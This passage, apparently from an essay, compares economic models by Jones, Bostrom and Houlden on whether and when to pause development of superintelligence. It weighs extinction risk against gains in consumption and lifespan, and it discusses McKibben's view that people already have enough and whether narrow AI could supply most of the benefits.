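| 2 | 4.5 | 57 per cent | 4 per cent |
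| 3 | 2.4 | 27 per cent | 2 per cent |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the cost of the first year is 12 per cent, and people should stop at once in all three cases. Jones admits he made up both risk figures, so the table is useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on them and on γ.

When γ is 2 or more, consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit. With Jones's numbers and a γ of 2, even infinite consumption would raise a person's well-being only from 6 units to 7. That gain would not justify accepting more than a one-in-seven chance of death. So if superintelligence offered nothing except wealth, people in rich countries would lose fairly little by stopping. Poorer people would lose more, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

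Longer life changes this result because it does not lose value in the same way. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan without making any year better, a person who valued every year equally would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of immediate death. Jones finds that such gains can make large risks of extinction acceptable even to a planner who gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present. Bostrom's limits are so high because nearly all the benefit in his simplest model comes from extra years.

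Jones's basic model has no safety research, so a pause achieves nothing in it. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the possibility of safety research. A coding error affected the pauses Houlden first published, and in the corrected version pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### Whether people already have enough

McKibben would say that people in rich countries lose nothing important by stopping, because their lives are already long and good enough. Bostrom discusses a similar idea, the "full cup", which holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond that adds little. He accepts that anyone who believes this should want to wait much longer for superintelligence, because building it sooner would risk the normal lifespan of the young and offer the old only extra years of little value.

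Bostrom thinks the idea confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, even in poor health, but not that they would want another thousand years or would risk their grandchildren's lives to get them.

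McKibben's view is also more convincing as a personal choice than as a rule for everyone. A person who has had enough can refuse treatment, but a permanent ban would make that decision for people who have not. A launch would not leave everyone free to live as they wish either, because it would endanger people who never wanted its benefits.

### How much narrow AI and ordinary science could provide

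A less demanding argument is that narrow AI and ordinary science could provide most of the benefits. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called the choice between superintelligence and no hope a false dichotomy, and supporters of the tools-only path would agree.

The loss from stopping is only the difference between what superintelligence would provide and what people could get without it. If ordinary medicine raised the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 100, Bostrom's formula would give a delay of 8.6 years instead of eight months in the case where the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. If medicine eventually gave people 1,000 more years, superintelligence would add only 400, and the highest risk worth taking for a longer life would fall from 97 per cent to 29 per cent.

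Bostrom agrees that treatments for ageing would make waiting much less harmful, even before they were available. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would harm them no more than a delay of less than ten years would today. But he doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then worldwide distribution. The same obstacles would slow treatments designed by a superintelligence, though his models assume that death rates fall as soon as it is launched.

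He doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are without superintelligence, which is a serious gap in a paper that is careful about other uncertainties. He says only that progress on ageing has been slow and that AI might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to pause late, when the available AI can do more for medicine. A civilisation that plans to stop for generations therefore also has reason to fund research on ageing from the start. If that research fails, people will keep dying at about today's rate for as long as the stop lasts.
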